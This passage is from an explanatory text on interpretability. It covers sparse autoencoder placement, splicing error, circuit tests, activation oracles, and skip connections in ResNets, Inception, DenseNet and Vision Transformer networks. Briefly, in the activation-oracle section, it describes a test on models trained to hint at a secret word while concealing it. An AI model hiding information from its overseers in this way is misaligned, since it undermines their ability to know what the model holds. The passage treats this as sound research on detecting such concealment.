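| Logical expressions | 75.87 | 58.81 |
| School mathematics problems | 70.17 | 62.55 |

The other methods used the model's output probabilities or its internal activations. A classifier can succeed on correlations alone, so these scores don't show that the graphs identify the causes correctly. Zhao and colleagues therefore also changed individual transcoder features their analysis had identified, and this sometimes corrected the model's faulty reasoning.

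## Sparse autoencoders at the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features and rebuilds the activation from them. Unlike a transcoder, which imitates an MLP, an autoencoder only has to reproduce its own input, so researchers can train one anywhere in a model. In a transformer, they usually choose the output of an attention layer, the output of an MLP layer, or the residual stream after a block. Autoencoders at these sites can be about equally accurate, but replacing the original activation with the rebuilt one degrades the model's output much more at the residual stream, where no other path carries information around the replacement.

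### Encoding and decoding an activation

For an activation x, the autoencoder computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec

The vector f(x) contains one activation per feature, and there are many more features than entries in x. The function σ sets most of these activations to zero. Each feature has a direction, its column in W_dec. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. The reconstruction error is ε(x) = x − x̂.

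Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, use JumpReLU for σ and train each autoencoder to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖f(x)‖₀

where ‖f(x)‖₀, or L0, is the number of active features. Earlier autoencoders used ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the activations instead.

With the penalty, an inexact reconstruction can have a lower training loss than an exact one. Suppose an activation is (5, 0.3) and the autoencoder has one feature for each of the two numbers. With both features active, the reconstruction is exact. With only the first, it is (5, 0), and the squared error is 0.09. If λ is greater than 0.09, dropping the second number lowers the loss, even if later layers depend heavily on that number, because the loss doesn't measure how the model uses the activation.

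A sparse autoencoder splits an activation x into a reconstruction x̂, computed from its features, and an error ε, so that x = x̂ + ε. We can therefore treat the features and the error as separate nodes in the computation graph. The features are a partial cut, even at the residual stream and at all positions, because the error bypasses them. Including the errors at all positions makes the cut complete. Splicing replaces x with x̂, which removes the errors, so it tests how well the model works on the features alone.

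### Where the error goes after a splice

If we replace the residual stream after block ℓ with its reconstruction at every position, the next block receives h(ℓ, i) − ε instead of h(ℓ, i), where ε is the reconstruction error. The block's skip connection carries the same altered vector, so later layers don't receive ε either. They can recover the missing information only by computing it from the reconstructions, because every path from the text to those layers passes through the reconstructions.

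Splicing at the MLP of block ℓ also leaves the stream at h(ℓ, i) − ε, but ε can include only what that layer has just written. The skip connection carries everything else past the splice unchanged. The same is true of an attention output. When the splice is at the residual stream, ε can include anything that the embedding and all the blocks so far have written.

The errors also differ in size. Lieberum and colleagues point out that one layer's output is typically only a small fraction of the residual stream. Two autoencoders with the same relative accuracy can therefore change the stream by very different amounts. Suppose, for illustration, that the residual vectors typically lie 100 units from their average and the MLP's outputs 10 units from theirs. If an autoencoder leaves 10% of the variance unexplained at each site, the typical error is √0.1, or about 32%, of that distance, which is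 32 units at the residual stream and 3.2 at the MLP.

The autoencoder's exact position within a layer also affects which errors reach the residual stream. Gemma 2, the model family that Lieberum and colleagues studied, normalises the output of each attention and MLP layer before adding it to the stream. Their MLP autoencoders reconstruct the vector after this step, so reconstruction errors enter the stream unchanged. Their attention autoencoders reconstruct the concatenated outputs of all the heads, before the matrix W_O and the normalisation. If an attention reconstruction has the right direction but the wrong length, the normalisation corrects the length, so the error doesn't reach the stream even though it counts as reconstruction error.

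### Why "loss recovered" does not compare sites

A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token. Researchers often score an autoencoder by comparing the loss after splicing with the loss after zero ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_splice) / (L_zero − L_original)

A score of 100% means that splicing does no damage, and 0% means that it does as much damage as zeros. The following numbers are invented:

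| | Residual stream | One MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Loss after zero ablation | 11.0 | 3.2 |
| Loss after splicing | 3.4 | 3.05 |
| Increase from splicing | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Loss recovered | 95% | 75% |

The residual-stream autoencoder scores higher, at 7.6 / 8.0 (95%) against 0.15 / 0.2 (75%) for the MLP autoencoder, but it increases the loss eight times as much. Its increase of 0.4 means that the probability of the right token falls by about a third on (geometric) average, while the MLP autoencoder's increase of 0.05 means a fall of about 5%. The MLP autoencoder would need an increase of only 0.01 to score 95%, whereas the residual-stream autoencoder would still score 75% if the loss rose to 5.0.

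This happens because the score's denominator is the increase in loss from zeroing the site. Zeroing the stream at every position removes all information about the text, and the resulting loss of 11.0 is the same as that of a uniform guess over about 60,000 tokens. Zeroing one MLP leaves the skip connection and all the other layers in place, so the loss rises only a little. For autoencoders at the same site in the same model, the denominator is fixed, so the score ranks them in the same order as the increase in loss does.

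Zeros are also a weak baseline. Suppose that replacing the MLP's output with its average raised the loss only to 3.12. A summary that always returned this average would recover 0.08 / 0.2 = 40% of the loss despite containing no information about the text. Lieberum and colleagues avoid both problems by using the increase in loss itself, which they call delta loss, as their main measure.

### Measurements in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2

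Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders at all three sites in each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each autoencoder has 64 times as many features as its activation has entries. The table gives the range over the six layers, with the average in brackets:

| | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 83–92% (88%) | 85–99% (93%) | 85–96% (91%) |
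| Active features per token | 127–215 (153) | 5–160 (87) | 54–108 (70) |
| Increase in loss after splicing | 0.01–0.05 (0.03) | 0.06–0.15 (0.11) | 0.24–0.58 (0.48) |
| Loss recovered | 93–99% (95%) | 88–99% (94%) | 92–97% (95%) |

On average, the loss recovered is almost the same at all three sites, but splicing in an autoencoder at the residual stream raises the loss about four times as much as at an MLP and about eighteen times as much as at an attention layer. The attention autoencoders had the advantage of using about twice as many active features as the residual ones. The MLP autoencoders used only slightly more than the residual ones, so sparsity probably explains little of the difference between the MLPs and the residual stream.

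We can estimate from these figures how much zero ablation raises the loss. In the fourth layer, the increase is about 12 for the residual stream and about 0.4 for the attention output. The first MLP is an exception among the components. Splicing there raises the loss by 0.10 with 99% recovered, so zeroing its output must raise the loss by roughly 10, though rounding makes this estimate very approximate. The skip connection bypasses this MLP like any other, but the rest of the model apparently needs its output.

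The autoencoder for that first MLP also needs only five active features per token. Pythia uses parallel blocks, so the first MLP receives only the current token's embedding, which leaves the autoencoder much less to encode.

Splicing at the residual stream after the last block still raises the loss by 0.55. No attention or MLP layer remains to make the error worse, so the increase comes entirely from what is missing from the vectors that the model turns into logits.

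*Gemma Scope* covers much larger models, with more than 400 autoencoders and over 30 million features in total. It includes autoencoders at all three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each autoencoder was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues released several versions of each with different numbers of active features, so researchers can compare sites at the same sparsity.

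At the same sparsity, loss consistently increased more at the residual stream than at the attention and MLP outputs, though the share of variance left unexplained was roughly the same at all three. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that even a small error in the stream can have a large effect on the loss, while a fairly large error in one layer's output has a limited effect. They add that replacing the stream with its average does far more harm than doing the same to a single layer's output. Since that comparison involves no autoencoder, it supports the view that most of the difference comes from the site.

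The errors also depend on position in the text. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, all three autoencoders were almost exact at the first tokens, but their errors then rose quickly. The attention error levelled off after about 100 tokens, and the residual error levelled off later. The MLP error peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that attention processes more information when more text comes before the token, while MLPs mostly process nearby words. A test on short texts would therefore make attention and residual autoencoders look better than they would on long ones. The Pythia figures come from texts of 128 tokens and the Gemma figures from texts of 1,024, which is one reason not to compare the two suites directly.

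### Circuits of features and errors

Marks and colleagues used both suites to find circuits made of features instead of whole heads and MLP layers. They wrote each activation as its active features plus the error, which changes none of the model's values, and treated every feature and every error as a node. They then used gradients to estimate how much each node affected the output and kept the nodes with the largest effects.

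Their main task was subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. To test a circuit, they replaced all the nodes outside it with their average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They left the first third of the circuit out of the test, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different ones.

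About 100 nodes were enough to account for most of the preference in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma 2 2B. With single neurons as nodes, accounting for half of it took around 1,500 in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B. The comparison is not quite fair, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry much more information than a neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors at the attention and MLP outputs did some damage, but removing them at the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance any circuit could reach, however many features it included.

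So the residual errors contain information that is necessary for the task, but they aren't sufficient for it. Removing only a few features eliminated the preference for the right verb, even with every error left in place.

A summary with large errors can still be useful for removing something from a model. In an earlier version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%. They examined the 67 features in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and removed those. The answers then matched gender 54.0% of the time, close to chance, and profession 88.5%. This method works as long as most of the unwanted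 signal passes through the identified features, even if the features miss other things the model uses.

### Autoencoders at every residual layer of GPT-2 small

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* uses an autoencoder at each of the model's residual layers. Its author removed one feature at a time on a chosen text, measured how the next layer's features changed, and drew an arrow for each of the strongest changes. The arrows formed chains of features that often ran through most of the model. For the text "Copyright (C", one chain was about being inside parentheses, two were about words beginning with C, and one was about acronyms.

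To test a chain, the author removed its features on a different text that should also depend on them. The table gives the change in probability, in percentage points, for the token that the model originally preferred. The control removed the same number of arbitrary features from the same layers:

| Chain | End of the text | Preferred token | Original probability | Chain removed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
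| Parentheses | "begins with ( and ends with" | ")" | 42.2% | −42.2 | −3.0 |
| Acronyms | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI" | 99.9% | −80.7 | −1.5 |
| C-words, first chain | "According to a new report from C" | "NET" | 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.8 |
| C-words, second chain | the same | "NET" | 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.9 |

The results for parentheses and acronyms are good evidence that those chains matter. The results for "NET" are little evidence, because removing arbitrary features had almost the same effect. There is stronger evidence for the first C chain's effect on the second most likely token, "iti", which lost 10.4 points when the chain was removed and 1.9 in the control.

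None of these tests required the autoencoders to be accurate. The published code subtracts the removed features from the original stream,

h′ = h − Σᵢ fᵢ · dᵢ

where the sum runs over the removed features and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in h′, together with all the other features.

The author also tried the opposite, removing every feature except those in the chains, which scrambled the model's predictions. The chains are necessary for some predictions, but the author concluded that the strongest version of the hypothesis, that they work as circuits by themselves, must be false.

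The failure is partly due to how demanding the test was. At the residual stream, no skip connection carries the removed information past the cut. The same test at one MLP's output would have left most of the stream intact, so even a poor choice of features might have passed. Setting thousands of features to zero also removes what all texts have in common, which can push the stream far outside its normal range, as the author suggests. Marks and colleagues replaced the missing nodes with averages and kept the errors that their method selected. Their small circuits preserved much of the behaviour.

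### How errors compound

Errors can build up across residual autoencoders as they do across the transcoders of a replacement model. With F for the next block, E for the autoencoder's reconstruction and h̃ for the altered stream, splicing at every residual layer gives

h̃(ℓ+1) = F(E(h̃(ℓ)))

The stream at layer ℓ+1 differs from the original for two reasons. Errors in block F's input change its output, and the next autoencoder adds its own error. That added error may be larger than usual because the autoencoder was trained on streams from the intact model.

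A small example shows how gradual losses can suddenly become total. Suppose a feature has strength 1, the blocks leave it alone, and each autoencoder returns 95% of it if it is above 0.9 and zero otherwise:

| Autoencoder | Strength received | Strength returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.903 |
| 3 | 0.903 | 0.857 |
| 4 | 0.857 | 0 |

Each autoencoder, tested alone on the original stream, would lose only 5% of the feature, but four in a row lose it completely. Even without the threshold, twelve in a row would reduce it to 0.95¹², or 54%, of its original value.

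Errors don't always build up like this. If every autoencoder drops the same weak direction, the first removes it and the later ones have nothing left to remove, unless a block writes it again. A later block can also amplify or suppress an earlier error. Testing autoencoders one at a time can't show which of these happens, so measuring their combined damage requires a run with all of them in place.

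Marks and colleagues prevent the build-up by adding each error back. Like the corrections in a local replacement model, this hides the accumulated damage but doesn't improve the autoencoders.

### Editing one position at a time

Keeping only selected features can work when the edit covers a small part of the network. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's written reasoning relies on the same features as a direct answer to the same question. They used residual-stream autoencoders, including those from *Gemma Scope*, on five models and four sets of questions. In each layer they encoded the vector at the answer position, once with written reasoning and once without, and found the features that were active both times.

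Subtracting these shared features from the direct run considerably lowered the probability of the answer, while subtracting the same number of other features had almost no effect. Keeping only the shared features largely recovered the answer, compared with keeping random ones. This contrasts with the failure in GPT-2 small, but the experiment changed only one position in one layer at a time, so later attention layers could still read the intact text at the other positions.

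The same bypass makes the results harder to interpret. The study takes a larger effect from removing the shared features as evidence of more faithful reasoning, and this effect generally peaked in the middle-to-late layers. But a small effect in an early layer could also mean that the information behind the answer is still at other positions and hasn't reached the answer position yet, as with the numbers in Yan's additions before block 17. This can't explain every difference between models, since the two Qwen models had large effects in most layers, but the experiment doesn't separate it from a difference in faithfulness.

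### Readers that turn activations into language

Someone still has to interpret a list of features. An activation oracle instead takes activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles from Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Claude models in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They ran the original model on a text, recorded residual vectors from one layer, and gave them to a fine-tuned copy of the model along with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?".

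The oracle's prompt names the layer and has one placeholder token for each recorded vector. After the oracle's second layer, the program changes the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the recorded vector. Dividing by ‖v‖ removes the length of v, which the original model's skip connections carry, so even a full set of positions reaches the oracle with something missing.

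In training, the vectors came from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the model, and the number of positions varied. Some tasks were questions about the text or the instructions behind it. In others, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded positions. The main tests used vectors from the 50% layer.

One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time when given the vectors at all positions of a prompt that didn't contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Vectors from a single token could give better results on this task than vectors from the whole sequence. The whole sequence contains at least as much information, but the oracle evidently can't always use it as well.

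Reading all positions at the halfway layer covers a complete cut, except that the vectors' lengths are lost. Reading one position covers a partial cut and leaves out the information at the other positions. In both cases, the oracle's input excludes what the second half of the model will compute. If training had stored the secret word in the weights of a later layer, the word might not appear in the halfway vectors at all. The vectors would still determine the output, but only together with those later weights, which the oracle doesn't have.

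*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists further problems, including vague and invented answers. An oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, without detecting anything the model has worked out. A more complete set of activations makes this easier, since it usually contains more of the text. The secret-word test largely avoids this problem because the word isn't in the prompt, but a question about a review's sentiment doesn't.

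That paper proposes feeding the oracle several layers and several positions at once. If the oracle already has all positions from an early layer, later layers add no new information about the text, because the model computes them from the early layer. They may still help, since they contain intermediate results that the oracle would otherwise have to compute. If the oracle has only a few positions, a later layer can also add information that attention has moved there from other positions.

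An oracle's answer is harder to test than an autoencoder's features because it is a sentence rather than a vector, so researchers can't splice it back into the model and measure the loss. They have to ask questions whose answers they already know, and success on those doesn't show what the oracle omitted.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) uses a different kind of reader, the Jacobian lens. (A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of very small changes.) The lens finds the concepts that an activation is "poised to verbalize" by measuring the activation's average causal effect on later outputs over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*,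 a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), places the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

Averaging favours effects that are similar across contexts. If a direction in the stream makes a word 10 points more likely in half of the contexts and 10 points less likely in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it matters in every context. The lens also measures effects on words, so it can miss a representation that controls something else, such as which positions an attention head attends to.

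The J-space is a partial cut even when read at every position, because it is only part of the residual stream in the layers where it appears, and the rest of each vector carries information past it. When experimenters prevented Claude from using the J-space, the model lost more complex abilities but still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, so much of what it does bypasses the concepts that this lens detects.

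## ResNets and other image classifiers: inside a branch or after the addition

Image classifiers had skip connections before transformers did. ResNets, the best-known family, add the output of a few layers to those layers' input. An explanation can therefore describe either the layers' output or the sum, and only the sum is a complete cut.

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks. Each layer outputs a feature map, which is a grid with a vector at each position. Each entry of the vector belongs to a channel, which might respond to curves or to a spotted texture. A convolution computes the vector at each position from a small patch of the previous feature map, using the same weights at every position.

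In a plain convolutional network, which has no skip connections, every full feature map is a complete cut. A single channel or a single position is a partial cut, because the others carry information past it. (During training, batch normalisation rescales each channel using averages over many images, which makes the other images side inputs. In a finished network these averages are constants.)

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) built the same networks with and without skip connections. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the plain network's error rose from 27.94% with 18 layers to 28.54% with 34. With skip connections, it fell from 27.88% to 25.03%. The skip connections had no weights, so both versions of each network had the same number of parameters. The output of a convolution is a complete cut in the plain network,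 but usually only a partial cut when there are skip connections.

### The residual block

A block of the original ResNet computes

y = ReLU(F(x) + x)

where x is the block's input and F, the branch, consists of two or three convolutions with ReLUs between them. Everything that later blocks use passes through y, so y is a complete cut, and so is the sum before the final ReLU. F(x) and all the activations inside the branch are partial cuts, because x also reaches the sum along the skip connection.

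A ResNet's stream is harder to split up than a transformer's because the ReLU after each addition means that a late feature map is not simply the sum of earlier branch outputs. For example, if the branch adds −3, inputs of 1 and 2 both become 0, and no later block can recover the difference. The later "pre-activation" ResNet moves the normalisation and the ReLU to the start of the branch and applies nothing to the sum. The normalised copy inside the branch is then only a partial cut, as in a pre-norm transformer.

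### Blocks that change resolution

Three blocks of ResNet-18, a small ResNet with 18 layers, halve the height and width of the feature map and double the number of channels. There x and F(x) have different shapes, so the shortcut usually has weights of its own:

F(x) + W_s · x

W_s is a 1×1 convolution, which transforms the vector at each position separately. It has a stride of two, so it uses only one position in every 2×2 square. Information at the other three positions can reach the block's output only through the branch. The branch is still a partial cut, but less information bypasses it than in an ordinary block.

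The complete cut also gets smaller later in the network. After the first stage of ResNet-18 it has 56 × 56 × 64 = 200,704 numbers, more than the 150,528 in the colour image. After the last stage it has 25,088, and it has 512 after the network averages each channel over all positions.

In a block with an identity shortcut, channel 25 of the sum is channel 25 of the input plus channel 25 of the branch's output. A block with a projection shortcut first multiplies the input by W_s, which mixes the channels, so channel 25 before the block may be unrelated to channel 25 after it.

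In *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2024) compared what each channel takes from the shortcut and from the branch. For each channel, an optimiser generated one image that strongly activates it on the shortcut and another that strongly activates it at the end of the branch. The "mix ratio" is the channel's activation after the addition for the first image, divided by its activation at the same point for the second. A high ratio means that the block mostly passes the input on, a low ratio means that the branch overwrites it, and a ratio near 1 means that the sum responds to both images.

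In the blocks that change resolution, most channels were overwritten. Channels in the ordinary blocks varied more, except in the last block, where every channel had a very low ratio. Channels that mostly passed on their input had smaller branch weights. The ratio suggests where the shortcut matters least, but it comes from two artificial images per channel. Measuring how much the network depends on a shortcut would require intervening on it.

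### Inception and DenseNet

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Inception module, which sends its input through four parallel branches and concatenates the results. Three branches use convolutions of different sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5), and the fourth uses pooling, which summarises each small patch. In the first module of GoogLeNet, the paper's network, the branches supply 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, or 256 in total. Each branch alone is a partial cut, because the other three bypass it, and all four together are a complete cut.

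A complete cut can cross different branches at different depths. In that module, the 3×3 and 5×5 branches first reduce their input to 96 and 16 channels. These two reduced maps and the outputs of the other two branches also form a complete cut, with 208 channels instead of 256.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the residual block a special case of the Inception block, with two branches, one of which leaves its input unchanged. But the two designs join their branches differently. If the branches output 5 and 3, a ResNet passes on their sum, 8, while an Inception module passes on both numbers, so the complete cut after an Inception module still shows what each branch computed.

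DenseNet, from *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016), concatenates outputs from different depths. Its layers form dense blocks, in which each layer reads the outputs of all the layers before it, along with the block's input x(0):

x(ℓ) = H([x(0), x(1), …, x(ℓ−1)])

Each layer adds a fixed number of channels, 32 in the paper's ImageNet models. The newest 32 channels are only a partial cut, because later layers also read the older ones directly. A complete cut after layer ℓ includes everything from x(0) to x(ℓ), which the paper calls the network's "global state". If a block starts with 64 channels, the complete cut after six layers has 64 + 6 × 32 = 256 channels.

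A transition layer connects each dense block to the next. *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020), a later version of the paper, describes this layer as batch normalisation, a 1×1 convolution and 2×2 average pooling. The next block reads only the transition layer's output, so that output is a complete cut by itself. If the layer halves the number of channels, the 256 become 128, on a grid with a quarter of the positions. An earlier output can leave the cut once no later layer reads it, which is the rule Yeganegi and colleagues use for "live" tensors. The same rule matters for the long skip connections of U-Nets.

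### Many paths through one network

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed to see a ResNet as a collection of many paths. In a network of pre-activation blocks, three blocks compute

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) + f₃(y₂)

where y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) and y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁). The input can go through each block's branch or around it, which gives 2³ = 8 paths for three blocks and 2ⁿ for n blocks. Every one of these paths still passes through y₁ and y₂, so each sum is a complete cut however many paths there are. Veit and colleagues substitute the formulas for y₁ and y₂ into the last line, and the sums disappear from the diagram, as they do from many circuit diagrams of transformers.

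Their main network had 110 layers in 54 blocks, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths, and classified small CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. After training, they deleted the branch of one block at a time and left its skip connection in place. The error hardly changed, except at the blocks that change resolution, where it rose modestly. A 200-layer ResNet gave similar results on ImageNet. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer version of VGG, a plain convolutional network, and deleting any one of its layers reduced its accuracy to chance.

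They then deleted several random blocks at once, and the error rose smoothly with the number deleted. With ten blocks gone, it was around 20%, up from 6.10% for the intact network. The paper calls the loss up to this point slight, although the error had roughly tripled. After 20 deletions, performance fell severely. Swapping random pairs of blocks, except those that change resolution, also raised the error smoothly, even though it put some late transformations before early ones.

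Deleting blocks removes long paths much faster than short ones. The share of paths through x blocks that survives when d of n blocks are gone is

C(n−d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. With 10 of 54 blocks deleted, about 34% of the paths through 5 blocks survive, 10% of those through 10, and 0.04% of those through 27, the average length. Overall, 2⁴⁴ paths remain, about a thousandth of the original number (the paper says a millionth, apparently by mistake).

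Short paths also mattered most in training. Veit and colleagues measured the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, along individual paths. They multiplied the average gradient size at each path length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the total came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. This estimate is rough because gradients along different paths can partly cancel. Veit and colleagues also trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, to keep the paths short. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's.

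### How far the ensemble comparison goes

An ensemble also gets worse gradually as members are removed, but its members are separate models whose predictions are averaged. The paths of a ResNet interact, because each branch receives a sum and responds to it nonlinearly. For example, if f₃(z) = ReLU(z − 1) and two earlier paths each deliver 0.6, the branch returns 0.2, while either path alone would give 0. So although we can count the paths, we generally can't divide the output among them.

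Much of the result may have a simpler explanation, which is that the branches of trained ResNets generally have small outputs, as Kaiming He and colleagues found. Deleting a branch therefore changes the next block's input only a little, whereas deleting a layer of VGG gives the next layer a kind of input it has never received. This would also explain why the resolution-changing blocks are more sensitive, since most of their channels take their values from the branch, at least in the network that Longon studied.

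Two other papers from 2016 supported the emphasis on short paths. *Multi-Residual Networks* put ten branches side by side in each block of a 14-layer network. With the same number of parameters as a 110-layer ResNet, this network had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.61% for the original ResNet design and 6.37% for the pre-activation one. A network with 8 layers and 23 branches per block had an error of 7.37%. A shallow network can therefore do the task nearly as well as a deep one, but this doesn't prove that the deep one works the same way. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* describes the ensemble as "dynamic" and argues that this makes very deep ResNets easy to train without losing the advantage of depth.

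### Deleting layers of language models

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark tried similar experiments on five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. They deleted single layers, keeping the skip connections, or swapped neighbouring ones. According to the summary in *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024), the models retained up to 95% of their original accuracy, and the middle layers tolerated both changes well, while the first and last layers were sensitive.

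In both sets of experiments, a network with skip connections can usually lose one middle block, or run some blocks in a different order, without failing. The blocks that are much harder to do without are those that change resolution in ResNets and those at the two ends in language models. Lad and colleagues, like Veit and colleagues, attribute the robustness to a collection of shallow paths. However, Lad and colleagues made milder swaps, exchanging only neighbouring blocks, and the summary mentions no transformer without skip connections that could serve as a comparison, as VGG did for ResNets.

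The robustness does not depend on special training in either case. Veit and colleagues did not use stochastic depth, a method that switches off random blocks during training. When they repeated the deletions on a network trained with it, resilience improved only slightly, mostly at the resolution-changing blocks. McGrath and colleagues also studied a model trained without stochastic depth. In their examples, removing one attention layer left most later attention layers almost unchanged, which fits the claim that blocks depend only weakly on one another. But later layers can also compensate for a missing one (the Hydra effect), so a small drop in accuracy does not mean that the deleted layer contributed little.

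### Features before and after the addition

How a researcher describes a channel in an image classifier can depend on where they measure it. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, compared each channel at the block's input, at the end of the branch and after the addition. In some channels, the input responded to a small version of a pattern, the branch to a larger version, and the sum to both.

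Suppose that in one channel, a block's input is 4 for a small cylinder and 0 for a large one, and its branch outputs 0 for the small cylinder and 4 for the large one. A researcher who examines only the branch will call the channel a detector of large cylinders. That is accurate for the branch, but later blocks receive the sum. After the addition, the channel is 4 for both cylinders, so it detects cylinders of either size.

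Longon counted a channel as scale-invariant if it passed two tests with generated images. Enlarging the image that best activated the block's input had to increase the branch's response. After the addition, the channel's responses to the input's preferred image and the branch's preferred image had to be within a factor of 1.5 of each other. About 18% of channels passed in each of two blocks (23 of 128 and 46 of 256). Ordinary photographs gave some support for this result. For the channels shown in the paper, the nine photographs that most activated the input never overlapped with the nine that most activated the branch, while the top nine after the addition often included photographs from both sets.

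To test whether these channels help the network recognise objects at different sizes, Longon replaced their activations after the addition with averages and enlarged the test images by cropping them. After adjusting for the drop on normal images, accuracy on enlarged images fell slightly but consistently more than it did when random channels were replaced. Because the replacement came after the addition, it removed the small and large versions together. The result therefore suggests that the channels matter for enlarged images, but not that the addition is the reason. Replacing only the branch's output, or only the copy on the shortcut, would test the role of the addition more directly.

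### Heat maps and contributions

Heat maps, which show the parts of an image that mattered for an answer, depend on the site too. A common method multiplies each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it. The branch's output and the sum before the ReLU have the same gradient, so the two maps differ by exactly what the shortcut brought. Suppose the gradient is 1 at two positions:

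| | From the shortcut | From the branch | After the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Position B | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

A map made inside the branch highlights B, and a map made after the addition highlights A. Neither contains an error, but only the map made after the addition includes everything this block passes to later blocks.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, use a more careful measure called Integrated Gradients. It changes the input gradually from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real one, and adds up how much each hidden unit hⱼ moves the output y on the way:

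contribution(j) = ∫ (∂y/∂hⱼ) · (dhⱼ/dα) dα

where α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. At a complete cut, the contributions add up to the whole change in the output, by the chain rule. At a partial cut, the part that travels along the bypass is missing. In the toy network of the first section, moving x from 0 to 3 raises y from 0 to 10. The contribution of r is 10, but that of m is only 4, because the other 6 go through the skip connection.

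The CODEC method computes how much every hidden unit contributes to the network's top answer and adds up the contributions within each channel. A sparse autoencoder then finds "modes", groups of channels that tend to contribute together. The researchers read 16 layers in ResNet-50, which matches its 16 residual blocks, and compare these layers to a site in a vision transformer "after the merge into the residual stream". So they evidently read each block's output after the addition, which is a complete cut.

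Across 50,000 ImageNet photographs, contributions were sparser than activations, meaning that fewer channels accounted for each answer. In the middle layers, modes found from contributions also matched image classes better than modes found from activations. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. With only those channels kept, the network could recognise only black widows. Two modes that matched violins picked out features such as shiny wood and hands, including in pictures of other classes.

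Removing channels became much more effective from block 6 to block 7, which Melander and colleagues suggest may reflect a change in how the network represents meaning. If their numbering starts at zero, as it does in one of their plots, the architecture might explain some of the jump, because block 7 is also where the resolution halves and the shortcut has its own weights.

The modes leave out a lot even though the site is complete. Melander and colleagues used only positive contributions to find them, so channels that contribute negatively to the answer are missing. They also summed each channel's contributions over the image, which discards their locations, although a separate step can trace a mode back to the pixels. Because a contribution is not an activation, a reconstruction of it can't be put back into the network, so they had to test the modes by removing or keeping whole channels.

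The CODEC paper also applies the method to ViT-B, a transformer for images, at three sites in each block: the residual stream, the hidden layer of the MLP, and the attention output before its final matrix. Removing the channels of a mode had the strongest effect in the residual stream, a weaker one in the MLP and the weakest in attention. This order depends partly on what can bypass each site. Deleting an entire MLP or attention layer from one block reduced performance by only about 10%, so removing some of its channels was unlikely to do much more damage.

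In the second half of ViT-B, removing the residual-stream modes found from activations hurt other classes more than the class they matched. Removing modes found from contributions did not have this effect. So even at a complete cut, the channels most active for a class are not always the ones that support it.

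## U-Nets: the bottleneck and the skip connections around it

Some skip connections in a U-Net cross almost the whole network, whereas those in a ResNet rejoin the main path after a few layers. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) introduced the U-Net design to outline cells in microscope images, which requires an output for every pixel. U-Nets later became the usual networks in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

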